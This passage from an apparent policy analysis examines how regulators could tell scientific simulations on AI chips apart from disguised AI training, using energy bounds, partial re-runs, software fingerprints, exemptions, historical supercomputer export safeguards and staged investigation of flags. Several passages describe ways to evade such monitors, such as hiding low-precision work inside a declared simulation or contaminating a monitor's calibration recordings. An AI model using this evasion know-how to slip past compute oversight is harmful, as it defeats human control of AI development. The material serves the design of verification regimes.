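These bounds all assume that the declared work uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is unusual for a simulation. Putting the researchers' 32-bit measurements into the same formula gives a rough estimate that an operator who declared a 32-bit simulation could hide 16-bit work at about half the chip's peak 16-bit speed. This assumes that the verifier knows the energy used and the number formats but does not re-run any of the work. The experiments did not cover 64-bit arithmetic.

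The bounds also depend on the assumption that the declared work ran. A meter reading cannot confirm this, since a different program could use the same amount of energy.

### Re-running part of the work

To check that the simulation ran, a verifier can repeat some of it. Baker and colleagues suggest this procedure for physics simulations:

1. The operator saves checkpoints, or snapshots of the simulation's state, throughout the run.
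2. The verifier chooses pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
3. The verifier starts the program from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and compares the result with the later one.

If a program analyzes many separate items, such as possible drugs, the verifier can re-run a random sample of them instead.

The sample can be fairly small. If a tenth of the segments between checkpoints are false, a random sample of k segments has about a 1 − 0.9^k chance of including at least one of them, which passes 95 percent at 29 segments. Rerunning 29 segments of a simulation with 1,000 segments of equal length adds about 3 percent to the computation. If the operator falsified only 1 percent of the segments, the same 95 percent chance would require rerunning up to about 300, which adds about 30 percent.

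A genuine simulation may not give exactly the same results when it is rerun. Baker and colleagues point out that results can depend on the type of hardware and on randomness in how it behaves, and simulations of chaotic systems such as the weather magnify small differences. If a rounding difference of 10^-16 doubles every 100 time steps, it grows to about 10^-6 after 3,300 steps. The verifier would have to use short segments or compare averages such as temperature and total energy. Comparing averages is less likely to flag an honest scientist, but the added tolerance might also let a false declaration pass.

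Saving and repeating a large simulation takes a lot of storage and hardware. One that keeps 50 gigabytes on each of 1,000 accelerators produces 50 terabytes per checkpoint, so 100 checkpoints take up 5 petabytes. Repeating even a short segment requires about 1,000 accelerators again, because the whole state has to fit in memory. If the work is secret, the accelerators must also be in a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart think could take years to create. A public research center could more easily repeat the segment on its own machine while an inspector watches.

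A successful re-run shows that the program produces the saved results, but the operator might also have used the same chips for something else, so the verifier has to check that the declared work accounts for the machine time. Suppose a group reports a LAMMPS simulation of 3.5 million atoms for 100 million steps, and a re-run processes 500 million atom-steps a second on one node. At that rate, the simulation should take about 194 node-hours. If the scheduler recorded 400, the group has to explain the other 206. Failed runs or a slow file system may be the reason, so the group would need to keep records of them.

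*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which three include re-running jobs and seven include on-site inspectors. The control regime it describes would power off hardware whose use the verifier cannot confirm. A group whose simulation does not reproduce closely when re-run could then lose access to its machine without having broken any rule.

Two newer proposals would reduce the need for inspectors to watch individual jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator might later have to show that its declared jobs match the hashes. Since one changed digit normally produces a different hash, a match would be difficult to show for simulations that do not repeat exactly. *Flexible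 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a signed receipt for each job. A center could combine a month of receipts into one statement that its chips did no AI work. This would be easy for researchers, but the center would need chips or add-on devices with the necessary security features.

### Cheaper evidence

Other checks use material that a research group already has or can easily provide. The table compares them with the more demanding checks.

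| Check | What it can confirm | Cost to a research group |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Who ran a job, when and on how many nodes | Almost none |
| Software fingerprints | Which known program the job resembles | An extra line in the job script |
| Output files | The group has plausible simulation data | Storage, and time to explain the files |
| Scientific results | The project produced research | Almost none, but the evidence arrives late |
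| Reading the code | What the program is written to do | Staff time, and some loss of confidentiality |
| Re-running a sample | The program produces the saved results | Frequent checkpoints and extra computing |
| Signature check | The chip's signals match recorded work | A witnessed recording of each type of job |

Scheduler records are useful for counting node-hours but are weak evidence of what a job did. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can give their jobs and programs any name, and that a program written in Python may appear only as "python." The SIREN software instead calculates a fuzzy hash of each program, which changes only slightly when the program changes slightly, so a center can recognize a new version of a known code. In a trial on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, 12 volunteers used SIREN for 13,448 jobs.

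Fingerprints like these could greatly reduce the share of unidentified software at a center like ARCHER2. They would not settle every case, because programs such as DeePMD-kit can either train a neural network or use one, and the verifier would need the job's settings to tell which. If the suspect is the center itself, rather than one of its users, the center supplies both the scheduler records and the fingerprints.

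An inspector can also check whether the output files cover the declared region and period, and whether quantities such as mass and energy stay within physical limits. The files alone do not show when or where the simulation ran, or how much computing it took. To use them to account for machine time, the inspector needs a measured speed for the program, as in the LAMMPS example.

Published results are convincing evidence that a group does real research, but they may appear a year or more after the job, and some honest projects fail and publish nothing. A publication record is more useful for judging whether a group's declaration is plausible than for confirming how the group used particular node-hours.

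For work that is not confidential, reading the code may give the most assurance for the effort. Baker and colleagues list this kind of open inspection as an option for non-AI jobs. Many scientific programs are already public, so an inspector could compare the group's copy with the published version and concentrate on the changes. Another of their options is to move the simulation to chips that are not specialized for AI. This would remove most of the suspicion, but it could be very costly for codes that run far faster on GPUs, such as the seismic inversion described earlier.

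## Exemptions, approved lists and escalation

No check on a declared simulation is both easy to carry out and conclusive, so a regulator has to decide which scientific users to check. It could exempt whole institutions, exempt projects that declare their work, or approve particular programs. It could also exempt nobody and investigate flags in stages.

| Design | Who decides | Burden on researchers | Error it leaves | How it fails |
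|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt institutions | Legislature or regulator | Almost none | Misses all training at exempt sites | An exempt site trains a covered model or lends out its machine |
| Exempt declared projects | Body that awards computing time | A declaration, updated when the work changes | Misses training inside declared projects | False or outdated declarations |
| Approve signed programs | Verifier's technical staff | A new approval for each version | Flags new code and misses training by approved code | An approved program is flexible enough to train a model |
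| Investigate in stages | Regulator, with an appeal panel | Questions for the few projects that stay suspicious | Inspects some honest projects and clears some disguised training | Stages repeat one another's mistakes or take too long |

### How the exemptions fail

Exempting institutions is the easiest way to remove false alarms, but it also ends the monitoring of those institutions. Argonne is a national laboratory with a long record in science, yet its AuroraGPT project has enough computing time to pass a threshold of 10^25 operations. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together, so a group of exempt universities, even small ones, might complete a run too large for any one of them.

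An institution's scientific name is also weak evidence that its work is harmless. In the 1990s, the computer maker Silicon Graphics sold a supercomputer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences without an export license. The academy helps develop long-range missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*. Honest users can lose access because of abuses like this. The US loosened its controls on supercomputer exports in 1993 and 1995, but revelations in 1997 about machines in Russia and China strengthened the case for tightening them (Johnston 1998).

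Exempting declared projects is more precise, and centers already collect proposals that describe the work. But 12 of the 75 INCITE projects combine simulation with training a model, so a declaration has to cover the types of job a project will run, not just its title. Someone also has to notice when the work changes.

When Israel wanted to buy a Cray supercomputer, officials disagreed about whether safeguards could work. The manufacturer thought weapons designers would avoid a machine on an open network, where others might see their data. A US official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access," as the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports. The Department of Energy eventually supported the sale of the Cray but opposed the sale of some smaller computers, because it thought scientists working on a bomb were less likely to be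 caught on in-house machines.

To approve a program, a verifier would inspect a version of its code and attach a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the file. The center would then run signed programs without further review. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports, contains an early form of this idea. Under that guidance, a large corporation with an exported supercomputer needed only one safeguard plan if it limited its remote users to certain applications. If remote users could run any program, each of their sites might need its own plan.

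A signature covers a program but not necessarily what a user does with it. A signed copy of Python would run any Python script, including one that trains a language model, and a signed copy of DeePMD-kit could train a neural network. The signature would have to cover scripts and settings as well, and scientists change those constantly. At a center with as much unidentified software as ARCHER2, much of the work might never get onto an approved list.

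Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version of the approved list for testing AI models. A protected area of the chip would run only code that both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

### What current rules and proposals exempt

Existing exemptions mostly cover AI developed by or for scientists. They release developers from legal duties, but they include no procedure for an inspector to follow when a climate model triggers a detector.

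| Rule or proposal | Treatment of science | Provision for simulations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempts universities doing academic research | None |
| California's SB 53 | No exemption for universities | None |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Depends on the customer and the amount of computing | None in the official announcement |
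| Baker and colleagues' verification options | Covers non-AI work on AI chips | Several ways to check it |
| Hardware that signs a receipt for each job | Lets a center show that its chips did no AI work | Indirect |

New York's statutory exemption depends on who the developer is, so it would not obviously cover a weather center or a national laboratory. The European exemption depends on the model's purpose, so a laboratory could lose it by offering a research model for other uses. California instead puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a level some large universities also exceed.

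The US chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license for advanced AI chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the limit for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations.

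The limit applies to computing capacity, whatever the customer runs on it. A data center that provides 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company exceeds the limit whether the company simulates weather or trains a language model. This avoids having to classify workloads, but it treats them all alike. BIS (2026) did not mention scientific computing when it announced the rule, but scientific users can raise the issue in comments, which the agency is accepting until January 19, 2027. Separate license conditions for chips sold to China require buyers to screen remote users rather than the programs they run (Federal Register, 2026).

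Some hardware proposals would restrict simulations much more. Scher and Thiergart find limits on the bandwidth between small groups of chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else, which is enough for the text that a language model reads and writes but not for training gradients. A climate model spread over thousands of accelerators would not run efficiently under that limit either. A research center would need an exemption from the hardware limit, which inspectors might find harder to grant for a few weeks than an exemption on paper.

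### The Cray at India's weather center

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when the US worried that supercomputers sold for weather forecasting could also help design nuclear weapons and missiles. India wanted one to forecast the monsoon, and its negotiations with the US deadlocked for a year.

The US and India reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. The US had reportedly dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and that inspectors be able to arrive unannounced, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the two countries signed the final agreements in October 1987. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament,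 that the US would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24.

The computer went to the national weather forecasting center in New Delhi, where it remained under direct US security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). In 1992, the Indian press reported that the center had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to do urgent calculations for combat aircraft and missiles, according to a 1993 Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray's officials, who had a commercial interest in selling computers, cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked. The refusal shows that staff enforced the restrictions on the computer's use against people with influence, though it doesn't show that nobody else misused it.

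A second sale fell through in December 1992, when India withdrew from a deal for a $10 million Cray supercomputer. Cray had built the machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials had spent two years arguing over how to stop its diversion to weapons work. By then India had spent a similar sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and India could use it in its nuclear program without US restrictions. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project still thought the policy was right, since it had at least forced India to build the machine itself.

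The most useful lesson may be the difference between the two customers. A weather center runs a few programs for one purpose, so staff can recognize a request that doesn't fit it. A general research institute has many users with changing projects, and US officials could not agree on safeguards for one such institute.

The official conditions also show how much work such safeguards involve. The standard plan in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, in a version from after 2006, requires a foreign buyer to:

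- use the computer only for activities that BIS has approved;
- block remote access unless BIS permits it;
- monitor security around the clock;
- inspect programs as necessary and remove any that break the license conditions;
- keep usage logs for at least two years;
- let US officials inspect the site, the programs and the logs at short notice.

Most commercial buyers only had to certify how they would use the machine, but some scientists faced direct restrictions. Tech Monitor reports that when the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray SV1, a camera watched the computer 24 hours a day and only a few officers with security clearance could use it. A senior weather forecasting officer who was not one of them said he could see the computer but not touch it.

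As of August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Export Administration Regulations still required applicants for a license to export high-performance computers to certain countries to submit a signed safeguard plan. A regulator could adapt the plan for a few large machines, but applying it to every university cluster would require far more inspectors and would repeat the conditions that made the Bangalore sale so difficult.

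### Investigating flags in stages

If nobody is exempt, the regulator can still spare most researchers by doing the cheapest checks first:

1. **Size filter.** Add up the accelerator-hours of all the project's flagged jobs, and set the flag aside if they could not reach the compute threshold. Keep the total, in case later jobs raise it.
2. **Declaration lookup.** Compare the flagged jobs with the project's declaration, the scheduler's records and any software fingerprints. The project should have filed the declaration before the flag, so that nobody can write one to fit the evidence.
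3. **Second signal.** Examine a different kind of telemetry. If power raised the flag, use network records to look for gigabytes of gradient sums.
4. **Questions to the site.** Ask which program ran, what it was for and why it differed from the declaration.
5. **Inspection.** Read the code and settings, and re-run part of the job if necessary.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 300 simulation projects in a year. A false-positive rate of 25 percent per project would produce about that many in a system ten times the size of INCITE and ALCC combined, if 10 percent of its projects were training. The rule has a threshold of 10^25 operations.

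The size filter assumes that chips run at peak speed. On that assumption, a third of INCITE projects could reach 10^25 operations, so 100 of the 300 flags remain. The rates for the next three stages are invented for illustration. The declaration lookup alone would leave 30 percent of those 100 flags unresolved, the second signal alone would leave 20 percent, and the questions alone would leave a third.

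| False flags left after each stage | Independent errors | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Size filter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Declaration lookup | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second signal | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Questions to the site | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If the stages' errors are independent, inspectors visit two innocent projects a year. Only six hear from the regulator at all.

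The errors probably won't be independent, because a program unusual enough to get past one stage uncleared is likely to get past the others too. A new seismic inversion code may be missing from the list of known software, exchange large gradient sums, and be hard to explain to a non-seismologist. In the middle column, a fifth of the 100 flags come from programs like this. The lookup leaves 90 percent of them uncleared, compared with 15 percent of the others. For the second signal, the figures are 80 and 5 percent, and for the questions they are 70 and 24 percent. Each stage's average failure rate stays the same, but ten innocent projects now face an inspection instead of two.

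If errors are fully correlated, the other two stages also fail to clear the flags that the strictest stage fails to clear. Twenty flags remain, and the questions clear none of them.

A regulator therefore can't multiply error rates from separate tests to find how often two signals are both wrong. The tester should record both signals on the same jobs and report that rate. Choosing signals with different causes also helps. A simulation that takes one step a second may produce a one-second rhythm in both its power and its network traffic, so finding the rhythm twice adds little. The amount of data the chips add up in each cycle is better evidence than a second sighting of the rhythm.

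With a threshold of 10^23 operations, the size filter would clear none of these projects, and every number below the first row would triple.

Real training can also escape at each stage. Suppose the detector flags 20 disguised training runs above the threshold, and the lookup, the second signal and the questions each wrongly clear 10 percent of them. If those errors are independent, 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the runs reach inspection and about five escape. If the errors are correlated, fewer escape, because the stages tend to clear the same runs. With complete overlap, two escape.

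The regulator can discourage evasion by inspecting a random sample of cleared flags. Inspecting 5 percent of the 98 flags cleared after the size filter in the independent case would add about five inspections a year. Each disguised run would have a 5 percent chance of being picked, so a developer who relied on ten would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one inspection.

### What nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly

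Kimpson compares an alarm from a signature check to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The alarm gives the verifier a reason to investigate, but the operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes several levels of concern in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). An "implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diverting nuclear material or misusing equipment, or a problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion. Examples of anomalies include denial of access, evidence of tampering, and a question left unresolved after follow-up.

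By these definitions, a single flag from a training detector is probably closer to an implementation issue than to an anomaly. A gap between the scheduler's records and the declared work would be a discrepancy. The regulator would record an anomaly only if the site refused access, someone had tampered with a sensor, or the site did not answer questions adequately. Using the milder term for the first stages would also make a flag less damaging to a research group's reputation.

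Another nuclear practice, the "mailbox declaration," could reduce the burden on research centers. A plant submits operating information to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, usually to support short-notice inspections. A computing center could submit its job list daily in the same way, and the regulator would consult it only after a flag or for a random check.

In records of international transfers, the IAEA also ignores mismatches of less than about 0.002 of a "significant quantity," which is roughly the amount of material that could make a bomb. The same fraction of a threshold of 10^25 operations would be 2 × 10^22. That is far stricter than letting each project leave a tenth of its hours unexplained, though a regulator would need its own reasons for choosing a figure.

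The comparison with nuclear material is limited because inspectors can go back and measure the material after an accounting mistake, whereas a finished computation leaves only the evidence that somebody saved. Centers can answer later questions about a computation only if they have kept logs and checkpoints.

### Delay, confidentiality and appeal

The time available for questions depends on the speed of the machine:

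longest safe delay = (threshold − operations already counted) ÷ operations per second

Suppose a flagged project has already used 4 × 10^24 operations under a threshold of 10^25. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take 174 days to reach the threshold. The whole Aurora machine, running at its HPL-MxP speed, would take six days. A fixed deadline would be either needlessly short for the cluster or dangerously long for Aurora.

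When time runs out, the regulator may want to stop the work. Baker and colleagues list escalating responses to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks follow, and in extreme cases the verifier could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its AI clusters. Pausing all of Aurora for a week would lose about 1.8 million node-hours, as much as a large annual award for one project. Pausing only the flagged job, after saving a checkpoint, would lose far fewer node-hours and also preserve evidence.

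Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter an operator from hiding one large violation among many small ones. Such penalties make sense between rival governments, but at a research center they would fall hardest on groups whose honest programs confuse the detector. The regulator should therefore not count repeated flags from a program it has already investigated.

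Confidentiality limits how far an investigation can go. Some projects use patient records or unpublished results, and El Capitan's main purpose is classified work on US nuclear weapons, so foreign inspectors could not read its programs. Baker and colleagues propose widening access gradually, starting with the operator's own employees and letting the verifier read the code only as a last resort. The regulator should also keep a flag confidential until it is resolved, since a rumor that a laboratory is training a secret model could do harm even if false.

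Researchers whose work is flagged as AI training need a way to challenge the finding. After an inspection, the IAEA usually has 60 days to report to the government, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. A flagged research group could receive a similar written statement, then appeal to a panel that includes a scientist who knows the type of program. For disputes between governments, Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions used in arms control, where experts from both sides discuss ambiguities before either side makes an accusation.

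A successful appeal should prevent the same false alarm from recurring, and the obvious way is to add the program's signal to the recordings of permitted work. The verifier must witness the new recording, because any training included in it could cause the monitor to miss hidden training later. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss every window of one kind of hidden training, without raising more alarms on declared work.
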